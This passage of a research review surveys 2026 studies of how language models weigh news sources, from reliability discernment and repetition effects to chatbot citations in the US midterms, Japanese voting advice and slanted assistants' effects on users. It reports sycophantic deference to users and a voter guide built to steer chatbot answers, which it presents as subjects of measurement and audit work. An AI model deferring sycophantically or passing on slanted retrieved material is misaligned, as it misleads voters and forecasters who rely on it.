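Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of whether models do the same, in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*. They asked 13 models questions with numeric answers, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. After the model answered, they told it that a named outlet had given a particular figure, then asked again. The figure was either the true value or a third, half, double or triple of it. The 132 outlets were real news sites, chosen to cover high and low reliability at three levels of popularity. The experiment had about 670,000 trials.

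Source discernment is how much more a model changes its answer for reliable sources than for unreliable ones. Ashkinaze and colleagues measured it as the rank correlation between the size of the change and the outlet's PC1 score, the combined reliability rating from Lin and colleagues. A model that ignored reliability would score 0, and all 13 models scored between 0.02 and 0.06. When two outlets made the same claim about the same question, the models changed their answers more for the more reliable outlet 51% to 52% of the time.

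Neither popularity nor reliability had much influence on the size of the change, with correlations of 0.07 and 0.03 respectively. The researchers accurately describe the models as relying about twice as much on popularity as on reliability.

Both measures probably understate discernment. The correlation pools questions whose answers differ greatly in size, so much of the variation in how far a model moves comes from the question. The paired comparison avoids that problem but counts ties as half. Models left their answers unchanged in nearly half of all trials, and these ties pull the result toward 50%. But the correlation reached much higher values in another part of the study, so it can detect an effect.

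Ashkinaze and colleagues also tested whether the models had reasonably been ignoring hearsay, since a user was telling them what an outlet had said. This time, they presented the claim as a snippet the model had found by searching the web. Discernment was 0.034 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.002 for GPT-5-mini, no different from when a user relayed the claim.

Newer models got better at judging claims but not outlets. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the correlation between how far a claim moved the model's answer and how much it would have improved that answer rose from 0.08 to 0.22, while source discernment fell from 0.06 to 0.03. None of the 13 models is current, so the latest ones may do better.

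The researchers assigned true and false figures to outlets regardless of reliability, so using an outlet's reputation would not have made the models more accurate. The experiment tests whether models use reputation, but it does not measure how much doing so would improve their accuracy on real news.

### Knowing a reputation and using it

A model could fail this test because it assesses outlets' reliability poorly, or because it assesses reliability well but doesn't use that assessment in its answer. To separate these causes, Ashkinaze and colleagues prompted the model to rate the outlet's reliability from 0 to 1 and then change its answer more for reliable outlets.

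The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with PC1, so the models misjudged many outlets. Wenzel Neves and colleagues found much higher agreement for American and German outlets, but these 132 outlets include many unpopular sites, which models tend to know less about. The ratings had a correlation of 0.46 with how far the models then moved. Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that models also fail to apply the judgments they make.

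The second figure may be too high. The models rated each outlet after seeing its claim, so an implausible number in the claim could have lowered both the rating and the change in the answer. If the ratings depended only on the outlet, and reliability affected the answers only through the ratings, we would expect a correlation of about 0.41 × 0.46 = 0.19 between PC1 and the size of the change. The actual correlation was 0.089.

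That is still about three times the score without the prompt, so asking for a rating first is an easy improvement, though a small one. Another prompt described the task as Bayesian updating and told the model to weight the outlet by its reliability. This also raised source discernment, but models changed their answers too readily and gave up correct ones more often. Asking the model to consider whether its first answer was right helped it keep correct answers. Step-by-step reasoning improved the model's handling of true and false claims.

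These results fit Lu and Zhang's finding that publisher labels made no difference to small forecasters, although those forecasters may never have received the labels.

### Conflicting sources and repeated text

Models show much clearer preferences when two sources contradict each other. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two tables about an invented person, building or event. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose which was right. Because everything was fictional, the model could not answer from memory. The researchers measured how much the probability of an answer changed when they labeled each table with an invented source.

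Models favored government offices over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government offices and newspapers to either kind of individual. Models also favored newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers, which is consistent with the small effect of popularity among real outlets.

Repetition reversed the models' order of preference among sources. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against social media sources in three ways and measured how much adding a source or a copy shifted the models' preference.

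| Social media side | Average shift in preference | Side the models favored |
|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a copy of the table | 33.9 points | Social media |
| The same user, with the table printed twice | 30.0 points | Social media |
| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 points | Government |

Printing one user's text a second time moved the models almost as far as adding a second user with a copy of it, while adding a second user without a copy hardly moved them. A careful reader would do nearly the opposite, giving two users more weight than one regardless of how many times the text was printed, and giving a second printing no weight. The same weakness may have helped restated arguments in Yang and colleagues' archive, and it would show up when a search returns five versions of one agency report.

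Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore repetition weakened the effect, but in most cases did not restore their original ranking of the sources. Training combined with a prompt about credibility worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer when a table was repeated as the original model gave when it was not. With the prompt added, the shift caused by repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.6 when the choice was between a government table and one with no source, and the model kept 73% of its original preference for the government. When the other table came from a social media user, the shift fell from 33.2 points to 7.2.

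The training might also make the model ignore real confirmation, because it learned to disregard a second identical table, which can come from an independent source. The researchers tested the effect only on tables with a forced choice between two answers and acknowledge that it may not carry over to realistic retrieval.

Other evidence on double counting is less alarming. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports signs that most models are sensitive to at least some forms of dependence between sources. In log-odds, five added articles raised the average forecast of Lu and Zhang's standard forecaster only about 1.7 times as much as one did, while five independent articles of equal strength should raise it five times as much. By the formula for correlated sources, a reader who assumed a correlation of 0.5 between the articles would show roughly the same 1.7 ratio. This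 comparison is crude because it uses average forecasts and because the added articles also displaced others.

### "Someone said"

News is largely reported speech, so it matters whether models discount a claim simply because someone else made it. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models a short description of a scene and a statement about it, then added a fact that made the statement more or less likely. In Jhang's example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest rain, but less so if there is a water-splashing festival nearby. The prompt introduced the fact either as "something else you learned" or with "Someone said that".

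Jhang ran 15 configurations, each a combination of a model and a way of running it. All 15 moved in the right direction when they had "learned" the fact, by 16 to 29 points on average. The movement was 2.0 to 8.9 points smaller with "Someone said" in 13 of them, all except gpt-oss-120b and a small Qwen model. In the three configurations from the original study, "Someone said" reduced the movement by about a tenth to a quarter.

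The discount also depended on whether the fact raised or lowered the probability. The table shows how much of its average effect on the probability a fact lost when "Someone said" introduced it, for the seven configurations that Jhang broke down by direction.

| Model | Effect lost, fact in favor | Effect lost, fact against |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 14% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 67% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10% | 1% |
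| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 5% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 11% | 18% |

In the last four rows, which cover the recent commercial models, hearsay supporting a statement lost 5% to 11% of its effect, while hearsay against it lost 18% to 33%. If the same happened with news, two attributed reports that should cancel out would leave a forecast too high, adding to the drift toward "yes" in small forecasters. However, Jhang did not test whether this difference was statistically significant, and the scenes did not involve forecasting.

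"Someone said" also made models move in the wrong direction more often in all seven of these configurations. The rate rose from 9.2% to 11.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 16.3% to 22.1% for OLMo-2. Jhang concludes that the wording changes the direction of updates as well as their size. Random variation could explain part of the increase, since the same amount of noise will reverse a small movement more often than a large one.

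The dataset records only the direction in which each fact should push, not how far, so it can't be used to tell whether the models discounted hearsay too little or too much. An anonymous "someone" is also a much weaker source than a named official or outlet. Khandoga and colleagues suggested that models treat Russian officials' statements as mere claims and discount them. Jhang's results make some discount plausible, but a statement would keep most of its influence after a discount of this size.

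### Sources with a stated record

Models give more weight to a source when the prompt says it is more accurate. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested four models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on multiple-choice questions they had already answered correctly. The new prompts included a sentence saying that a source endorsed a wrong answer and had been right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the stated accuracy was higher. When a user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

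Following a false claim can be the right response to the evidence. Suppose a question has ten options and a source's errors fall evenly on the nine wrong ones. If the source is right 90% of the time, it is 81 times as likely to endorse an option when that option is correct as when a particular other option is correct (0.9 against 0.011). A model that gave its own answer 95% and the endorsed one 2% should then lean slightly toward the endorsed one. If the source is right only half the time, the ratio falls to 9, and the model should keep its answer. Shapira and colleagues likewise judge an update by the support available when the model makes it, and treat Bayes' rule as a standard rather than a description of what models do.

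They also chose wrong answers that another model found plausible, which probably made the claims more persuasive. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that models adopt a source's error more readily when it matches an answer they already consider likely. A model that tends to predict capture might therefore accept slanted reports of an advance more readily than slanted reports of a successful defense.

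Making models more skeptical in general also makes them less responsive to good sources. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. But when a credible source made the suggestion, Opus followed it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet. Half of the suggestions in this test were correct. Prompts telling models not to defer to users also made them respond less to good sources. In two small open models, Shapira and colleagues switched off 1,000 internal weights that supported deference to users, and the models then accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources too. An instruction to distrust the news could likewise make models less responsive to reliable outlets.

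The test closest to forecasting is in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026). Six models read a log in which two invented villagers each forecast a river's level every week for 20 weeks. One was right 18 times and the other 10 times. The models then rated new river forecasts, and their belief ratings were 15.5 to 41.1 points higher when a forecast came from the better forecaster.

If high and low water are equally likely, a reader who took the records at face value would believe the better forecaster 90% of the time and the worse one 50%, a gap of 40 points. Allowing for luck in a short record reduces the gap to about 36. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (37.8) and Qwen3.5-27B (41.1) were close to this, while the other four models, including GPT-5 (19.3), distinguished too little between the two forecasters.

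Five of the six models also trusted the better forecaster 18 to 30 points more about the hidden natural causes of events in the village, such as a summer fever. Whether a record should carry over like this depends on how similar the tasks are. A model might trust an outlet too much on the war in Ukraine because the outlet has a good record on American elections.

### What a name does to the reading of an article

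Models associate outlets' names with political leanings. Park and Kim (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models to label articles as left, center or right, first with no outlet named and then with each of nine outlets named on the same text. Naming an outlet moved the labels toward its known leaning in all six of the main models they tested. Articles without a strong slant were affected most.

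It is partly reasonable for models to react to an outlet's name, because when the text gives few clues, the outlet's reputation is useful evidence about which facts the article may have left out. But models also reacted to outlets that don't exist. For Qwen 2.5 72B, invented right-wing names moved the average label 0.36 to 0.45 to the right, on a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right). Such a model would label a new outlet's articles as further right just because the outlet's name sounded conservative.

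Naming an outlet also changed summaries. With Mistral Small, the share of people and organizations described negatively differed by an average of 16 percentage points between a summary written with an outlet named and one of the same article with no outlet named. This average ignores the direction of each difference, and the outputs are generated with some randomness, so some difference would appear even if the researchers ran the same prompt twice.

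Park and Kim then had GPT-4.1 repeatedly rewrite the labeling prompt to reduce the effect. Their overall score combines how far labels move and how often they move in the direction of the outlet's leaning. For Qwen, it fell from 0.529 to 0.279, mostly because agreement with the outlet's leaning fell from 0.605 to 0.088. The size of the shifts fell only from 0.439 to 0.385, so the name still changed the labels almost as much, but no longer in a consistent direction. This suggests that Qwen was still sensitive to names, although Park and Kim take the lower score to mean that it was not. With Gemma 2 27B, the same prompt reduced the size of the shifts from 0.479 to 0.178 and left their direction mostly unchanged.

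### Why the results differ

The studies seem to disagree about whether models care who is speaking, but they asked the models to do different things.

| Sources | What the model judged | Information about the source | Effect of the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 real outlets | One numeric claim | Name | Almost none for reliability |
| Invented offices, newspapers and individuals | Two conflicting facts | Type of source | Clear preference, reversed by repetition |
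| An anonymous "someone" | A fact about a scene | None | Slightly smaller updates |
| Sources with a stated accuracy | A wrong answer to a question | Percentage correct | Grows with accuracy |
| Two invented forecasters | A new forecast | Log of 20 forecasts | 15 to 41 points |
| Nine real outlets | An article's political leaning | Name | Label moves toward the outlet's leaning |

A model's preference between sources is easy to see when two invented facts conflict, because the model has only the sources to base its choice on. When it reads a single claim about the real world, what it learned in training also affects its answer. Telling a government office from a username is also much easier than ranking 132 news sites, and a model can use a stated accuracy rate without having learned anything about the source.

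The results on outlet names suggest that ignorance of an outlet's slant is only part of the problem. Models can connect an outlet's name with a political side when labeling an article, but they may not use that connection when deciding how much to trust the article. A forecasting system could help by showing each outlet's past record beside its articles, including which way its errors usually went. None of these experiments tested this with slanted news.

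These studies also provide little evidence about slant itself. Most used numeric facts, exam questions or invented details, and varied the source's reliability rather than its political side. PC1 doesn't measure slant, so even a model with perfect source discernment could treat two outlets with opposite slants alike. A direct test would attribute the same report of an advance first to an outlet known to favor the attacker, then to one known to favor the defenders. In the worked example, a reader who knew the outlets' habits would raise their estimate from 10% to 14% in the first case and to 31% in the second.

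## Which outlets chatbots used in the 2026 US midterm elections

In everyday use, chatbots find their own sources. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) cites a recent survey in which two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information. Around the midterm elections of November 3, several groups asked chatbots about the races and recorded which websites the answers cited. These audits measure exposure, or which sources reach the model and the user. They provide much less evidence about pass-through, or how much a source's slant carries into the answer, because almost nobody repeated the questions without the slanted source.

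### Five models on 35 Senate races

For *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) asked five models the same simple, open-ended question about each of the 35 Senate races, every day for the last 18 days of the campaign. They collected more than 15,750 answers, about five per model per race per day, and traced what the models searched for, found and cited.

| Model | What it searched for | News outlet it used most |
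|---|---|---|
| GPT | Candidates' positions, hardly ever polls | AP |
| Gemini | Candidates' positions, hardly ever polls | PBS |
| Claude | Polls in 30% of answers, positions in 6% | Yahoo |
| Grok | Candidates, issues and how to vote | New York Times |

About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites, mostly state election offices, and almost a fifth were to the candidates' own campaign sites. More than half of Claude's citations were to news. It also often cited Wikipedia and polls, but almost never campaign or government sites. It's hard to say which mix is more slanted. Campaign sites are very one-sided, but an answer that draws equally on both candidates' sites may be balanced. Readers can also tell from a campaign site's address whose it is, while the slant of a news report is harder to see.

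When two models answered the same question on the same day, they usually had less than 10% of their sources in common. They could still have used the same reporting, because Yahoo republishes other outlets' articles. For example, Claude and GPT could have read the same AP report at two different URLs.

Some models cited Kalshi, a prediction market, more often than any poll-averaging site. Seeing a market price could make their forecasts less sensitive to slanted articles, as on ForecastBench's market questions, but the models would also copy the market's mistakes.

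### Partisan sites that look like local news

For years, political groups on both sides have published partisan sites and papers styled as local news. Axios' *Democrats' swing-state local news ploy* (2022) described a network of at least 51 sites that mixed local sports and attractions with articles favoring Democrats. NPR's *Right-wing "zombie" papers attack Illinois Democrats ahead of elections* (2022) described papers attacking Democrats that arrived in Illinois mailboxes.

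NewsGuard tested whether seven chatbots cite partisan news sites, using election prompts involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites, and published the results in Politico in September 2026. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one partisan site, and only one identified a cited site as partisan. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in showing that chatbots need source ratings because it sells them, including through a $4.95-a-month browser extension that displays them inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

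| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan site (of 24) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17 | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 13 | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 13 | 54.2% |
| Claude | 12 | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 10 | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 9 | 37.5% |
| Grok | 7 | 29.2% |

Each chatbot gave only 24 answers, so only the largest differences between them are reliable. The 95% intervals for ChatGPT (about 51% to 85%) and Grok (about 15% to 49%) do not overlap, but the five chatbots in between could easily rank in a different order in another test. NewsGuard also built the prompts around twelve known sites, so the overall rate of 48.2% is probably much higher than the rate for ordinary questions about the election.

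Left-leaning sites appeared in 61 answers and right-leaning ones in 20. No answer cited both, since the two counts add up to the 81 answers that cited any partisan site. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period. If they had published three times as many relevant articles, a chatbot with no political preference would produce roughly this ratio. To detect a preference, NewsGuard would have to compare the citations with the number of articles available from each side.

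The share of answers that cite at least one partisan site also rises with the number of citations. If 5% of a chatbot's citations were to partisan sites, distributed at random, 14% of answers with three citations would include one, compared with 40% of answers with ten. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026), another audit of the midterms, reports 1,571,181 citations in 151,872 answers from seven AI products, or about ten per answer. A chatbot may therefore look worse than its rivals only because it cites more sources, even though each source may have less influence on the answer.

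NewsGuard's counts do not establish its analysts' claim that voters were "unknowingly being served partisan talking points in the guise of neutral news summaries" (quoted in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?*, 2026). A link to a partisan site shows that the chatbot found the site, but the sentence beside it might give only the date of a debate. The claim is most plausible for the 7.7% of answers (13 of 168) in which a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

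The web address of one of these sites, the Alaska Independent, was registered on May 30, 2026, a few months before the audit. Novaknown reports that American Independent Media was behind the site and that One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, was behind a rival, the Alaska Navigator. A model trained before the site existed can't have learned its reputation and would have to look up its owner. The name doesn't help identify the owner, since the similarly named Juneau Independent is an unrelated local newspaper.

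### A voter guide that chatbots liked

Chatbots can cite a small site often if it suits the questions people ask. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) discusses a Washington Post investigation of the Ballot Brief, a voter guide that one man built with AI to influence chatbots' answers about the election. In the Post's tests, ChatGPT cited it in 22% of answers and Copilot in 75%. Claude relied on established nonprofit guides in the first round of tests but often linked to the Ballot Brief in the second.

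The Post also had six chatbots write more than 3,000 voter guides, covering addresses in every US county. Schaul and Duncan found frequent errors, such as a Senate race in Missouri that wasn't taking place. Many of the errors came from cited websites that were wrong and seemed to have been made with AI. A shared error is better evidence that a site influenced an answer than a citation alone, because a distinctive mistake that appears first on a page and then in the answer probably came from that page. Slant made of true facts can't be traced this way, because a model that mentions a candidate's missed votes, for example, could have found them on a partisan site or in the official record.

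### Voting advice in Japan

*Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?* (Miyazaki and Hall, 2026), a study of Japan's general election in February 2026, comes closer to measuring influence because the researchers repeated part of it with web search turned off. They created 36,300 profiles of imaginary voters and asked five model configurations to search the web and recommend one of eleven parties. Each profile gave the voter's sex, region and type of area. Most also included a left- or right-leaning opinion on one of 12 issues, and a control group had no opinion.

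When a profile included a left-leaning opinion, the models usually recommended the Japanese Communist Party. Opposition to amending the constitution raised the party's share of recommendations by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Other parties also held each of these left-leaning positions, so matching voters to policies doesn't explain why the Communists came first. One exception was support for cutting the consumption tax, which hardly raised the party's share in any model.

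Miyazaki and Hall attribute the pattern to which sites the models could read. The party publishes a newspaper, *Akahata*, on an open website, while major Japanese newspapers restrict AI crawlers. The party's site was among the three most cited for GPT-5 Mini and for both versions of Grok 4.1 Fast. In a separate test, four models labeled 30 web addresses as news or public relations, 100 times each. They almost always labeled newspapers and broadcasters as news, but some also gave that label to certain party pages. Miyazaki and Hall accept that *Akahata* is a borderline case, since it looks like a newspaper and calls itself one.

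The citations only partly support this explanation. Party sites were the largest group of sources in 42% of GPT-5 Mini's answers. National newspapers were the largest group in 48% of answers from Grok without access to posts on X, so the newspapers' barriers can't have blocked all access. If the explanation were complete, Grok should have recommended the Communists much less often than GPT-5 Mini did. When answers to left-leaning profiles named a party, GPT-5 Mini chose the Communists about 72% of the time and Grok about 61%. The difference is in the expected direction, but it's small compared with how often both models chose the Communists.

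Tests without search weaken the explanation further. In March, after the election, Miyazaki and Hall ran newer models on 100 profiles each, with search on and off. The table shows how many percentage points a left-leaning opinion added to the Communist Party's share of recommendations.

| Model | With search | Without search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +56 | +60 |
| Grok 4.20 | +46 | +40 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +43 | +42 |

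A fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, almost always refused to answer without search. The average for the other three was about the same with or without search, so these models seem to have had the tendency before searching. They may have acquired it from *Akahata*'s open archive during training, in which case blocking the site now would make little difference. However, each figure is based on 48 left-leaning profiles and four controls, and this test could miss a search effect of 10 points or more.

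Older models gave mixed results on a larger set of 1,100 profiles. Turning off search greatly weakened the effect for GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not for GPT-4o Mini or Grok 4.1 Fast, so retrieval probably matters for some models. In an appendix, Miyazaki and Hall say the pattern seems to be a structural feature of the models rather than a response to web search, which is hard to reconcile with their abstract.

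They also ran Grok 4.1 Fast with and without X. When Grok had access to X, it cited X more than any other source, but no party's overall share of recommendations changed by more than 2 points. Recommendations changed much more on individual issues, so reporting only the overall shares would wrongly suggest that X hardly mattered. Grok recommended the Communists to voters opposed to nuclear power about 92% of the time without X and 67% with it. For voters who wanted married couples to be able to keep separate surnames, the Communists' share rose from about 30% without X to 46% with it.

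In Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, Hall argues that when publishers block AI crawlers, chatbots are left to rely on political parties' material, and that negotiated access would serve voters better. Hall discloses consulting income from Meta and two other organizations. The concern is reasonable, but the results without search suggest that access to newspapers alone would not change the newest models' advice.

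Models don't favor the far left in every country. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026), Gemini 3 Flash advised 6,022 German survey respondents based on their policy preferences and priorities. It hardly ever recommended the left-wing parties Die Linke and BSW, and it recommended the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as a standard method of matching voters to parties did.

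### Foreign propaganda

Chatbots did better in a test that NPR and NewsGuard published in August 2026. The two organizations asked chatbots and search engines questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

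This is consistent with the September audit. Once fact-checkers have refuted a false story, a search is likely to find the refutation. An article in the Alaska Independent might contain nothing false, which would leave fact-checkers nothing to refute. NewsGuard also scored the two tests differently. In August, a chatbot that cited a propaganda site to refute it could do well, while in September any link to a partisan site counted against the chatbot.

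Chatbots have more trouble with new falsehoods. On October 20, a video that was probably made with AI accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the video's false claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, which links the video to Russia. One likely reason is that early searches found the accusation before a correction was available. A forecasting system that reads the latest news about a Senate race or a Ukrainian town would face the same problem.

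### Earlier audits of news sources

The audits from 2025 used older models but had better baselines. Minici and colleagues compared 504 answers from three models with 168 Google News searches. Besides GPT-4o-mini's narrower choice of outlets, they found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned about 13 outlets per topic, while Google News returned about 20. Gemini 2.0 Flash returned about 15, which was not a statistically significant difference from Google News. Claude often chose government bodies and advocacy groups, such as the White House and the American Civil Liberties Union. In 2026, Miyazaki and Thompson found that Claude almost never cited government sites. Both the model and the question had changed, so an audit of one version is weak evidence of how the next will choose its sources.

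Business agreements may also affect which outlets chatbots use. Minici and colleagues listed 68 outlets with public partnerships with OpenAI and found that GPT-4o-mini ranked them higher and gave them a larger share of its results than the other systems did (p < 0.001 for both). But all three models gave the Guardian less prominence than Google News did, even though the Guardian's owner has a partnership with OpenAI. Describing the user as left-wing or right-wing, rich or poor, or young or old did not significantly change the choice of outlets.

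Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, tested models on news articles from 2024 labeled left-leaning or right-leaning. The models cited left-leaning sources more often than standard keyword and embedding-based search did. In controlled experiments, the models preferred outlets known to lean left, rather than left-leaning content. They had trouble identifying an article's slant from its text, but recognized an outlet's politics almost perfectly from its name.

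Minici and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini and Claude leaned further right than Google News. This could be consistent with the result above, because the two groups used different baselines. Earlier audits had found that Google itself favors left-leaning outlets, so a model could be to the right of Google News and still to the left of an even mix. The apparent political preference may also be partly a preference for outlets with good reputations, since Loru and colleagues found that models more often rated right-leaning outlets as unreliable.

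Dai and colleagues' result also shows why citations are a poor measure of influence. Outlet names affected which articles the models cited, but Ashkinaze and colleagues found that an outlet's reliability had almost no effect on how much its claims changed an answer. A model may therefore choose sources by name but give similar weight to those it chooses.

### How to measure the influence of a cited source

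Citations are an imperfect measure of a source's influence, because a model may link to a page it hardly used or use a page without linking to it. In the Japanese study, Gemini 2.5 Flash had web search turned on but included links in only 0.1% of its answers. Counting those links would suggest that it saw almost nothing from party websites, although its recommendations of the Communist Party depended on search more than most.

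To measure pass-through, researchers would have to save the pages behind an answer and run the model again with one of them changed. Suppose a chatbot reads six pages about the Alaska Senate race, one of them from the Alaska Independent, and gives the Democrat a 54% chance of winning. The researchers would keep the question, the model and the other five pages the same, and compare four versions of the sixth:

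- the original article
- no article
- a neutral report on the same events, of the same length
- an article from the Republican-aligned Alaska Navigator on the same events

If the forecast were 54% with the original and 52% with the neutral report, pass-through would be 2 points. The version with no article would show how much of the change came from having any sixth page, as balanced articles did in Lu and Zhang's experiment. The Navigator version would show whether slant toward the other party moves the forecast as much. For questions without a probability, the researchers could score the answer's stance or count how many facts it kept from each side.

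They would need to run each version about 110 times to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point shift on a single question, assuming as much random error as Lu and Zhang's forecaster had. It would be better to spread the same total number of runs across many races, because the effect of one article may not be typical.

A test with saved pages measures how much an article influences the model once the model has read it. A second test could use live search, block the whole site and let the model look for a replacement. If the model found the same claims on another site in the network, its forecast might not change, even though the original article had been influential. Someone deciding whether to block a site needs the live test, and someone trying to make a model less sensitive to slant needs the saved-page test.

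The nearest thing to such a test during the midterms was informal, and it removed polls rather than a slanted outlet. In *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, Wheeler (2026) told ten chatbots to consult polls, betting markets and his own election model, and all ten predicted that Democrats would win the Senate. Without the polls, six predicted that Republicans would keep it. Some of those changes could be random, since there was only one answer per chatbot, and removing good data should change a forecast. The chatbots' initial agreement may also be weak evidence for their forecast, because Wheeler had pointed all ten to the same few sources.

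## How people's forecasts and opinions change with a slanted assistant

Randomized experiments can show how a chatbot's answers affect the people who read them, which citation audits don't. A slanted assistant could change a person's opinion, make their forecast less accurate, or lead many users into the same error. These outcomes need separate evidence. An experiment can show that people's opinions on a basic income changed, but not that they got worse. Individual forecasts can also become more accurate while their errors become more alike.

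### Forecasting with a flawed assistant

In *AI-augmented predictions* (2025), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues asked 991 people in November 2023 to forecast six numbers for the end of December, including a share index, the number of refugees and migrants reaching Europe by sea, and the computing power of the Bitcoin network. Two groups could consult GPT-4 Turbo. One group's version had a prompt based on the habits of superforecasters, and the other's was instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had an older, weaker model instructed not to forecast. The table gives average errors, scaled by how much the control group's errors varied on each question.

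| Assistant | Error, all six questions | Error without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Well-designed | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Flawed | 0.64 | 0.47 |

The well-designed assistant reduced errors by 24% and the flawed one by 28%, a difference well within chance. On the Bitcoin question, some people may have confused computing power with the currency's price. Without that question, the reductions were 41% and 29%, a significant difference, but the researchers decided to try this only after seeing the data.

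When the researchers asked the flawed assistant directly for forecasts, all six were too high, by 13% to 471%. Its users still had smaller errors than the control group on five of the six questions, probably because even a poor estimate from a strong model rules out wild guesses. Someone with no idea how many commercial flights operate in a day benefits from a figure that is 46% too high. Such an estimate can help less when people forecast the probability that a town will fall, because every answer lies between 0% and 100%.

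Bad advice could still be harmful despite this result. The control model was weaker and also gave no forecasts, and no group worked without an assistant, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause of the gain, as Xu and colleagues also point out. On the refugee question, the flawed assistant's own forecast was almost six times the true number. Its users had an error of 0.68, barely better than the control group's 0.71, compared with 0.34 for users of the well-designed assistant. Neither assistant could search the web, and overconfidence differs from a slant toward one side.

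The more weight a person gives an assistant's advice, the more its slant affects their forecast. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports weights of 0.55 and 0.65 for two kinds of AI assistant, with the rest going to the person's initial forecast. Suppose an official at the relief agency thinks the town has a 5% chance of falling, and a slanted assistant says 8.5%. With those weights, the official ends up at 6.9% or 7.3%. The agency should move its stock at 7%, so only the higher forecast would justify the move. When people saw recommendations from both assistants, the two weights added up to 0.65, so adding a second assistant with the same slant would not reduce the slant's effect.

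### Conversations with a slanted model

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had 299 Democrats and Republicans talk with a version of GPT-3.5 with liberal, conservative or neutral instructions. Nobody told the participants that the model might be biased. In one task, they discussed obscure topics such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. In five of eight comparisons with the neutral model, participants' opinions moved toward the biased model's side. In the other task, each participant played a mayor dividing a budget. Democrats who talked with the conservative model moved an average of 8.4% of the budget from education and welfare to public safety and veterans. Republicans who talked with the liberal model moved the same amount the other way.

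The slanted models used mostly the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one, but they stressed different aspects of the budget, such as safety or fairness. Slanted articles often work in the same way. About 54% of the people who talked with a slanted model recognized its bias, but they shifted about as much as those who didn't. People who said they knew more about AI than most shifted less in a few comparisons, but the researchers didn't assign that knowledge at random, and they call the result a hypothesis to test.

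He, Horne and Nevo (2026) tested something closer to slanted retrieval in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*. They limited a GPT-5.1 chatbot's web search to outlets that AllSides places on either the left or the right, and told the model to adopt the matching political outlook. In two experiments, 705 Americans rated their trust in headlines from 1 to 5, asked the chatbot about them and rated them again. The left-wing version judged 88% to 91% of true headlines correctly, and the right-wing version 80% to 86%.

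People followed the chatbot's verdicts, including the wrong ones. When it confirmed a true headline, trust rose by 0.9 to 1.1 points, and when it wrongly called a true one false, trust fell by about 1 point. Sharing the chatbot's politics made little difference, even though colored badges showed each source's political leaning. The experiment can't separate the effect of the sources from the effect of the political instructions. Both versions of the chatbot also had to consult fact-checkers where possible, which probably made their verdicts more similar.

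### One-sided summaries

Many people read AI summaries without conversing with the AI. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages on four debated health issues. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits or harms, and others had no summary. Both kinds of summary moved attitudes toward their side by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Summaries that stressed harms also changed support for policies by 0.23 standard deviations, but those that stressed benefits had no clear effect on it. Summaries that stressed benefits influenced people more if they trusted AI or knew little about the issue.

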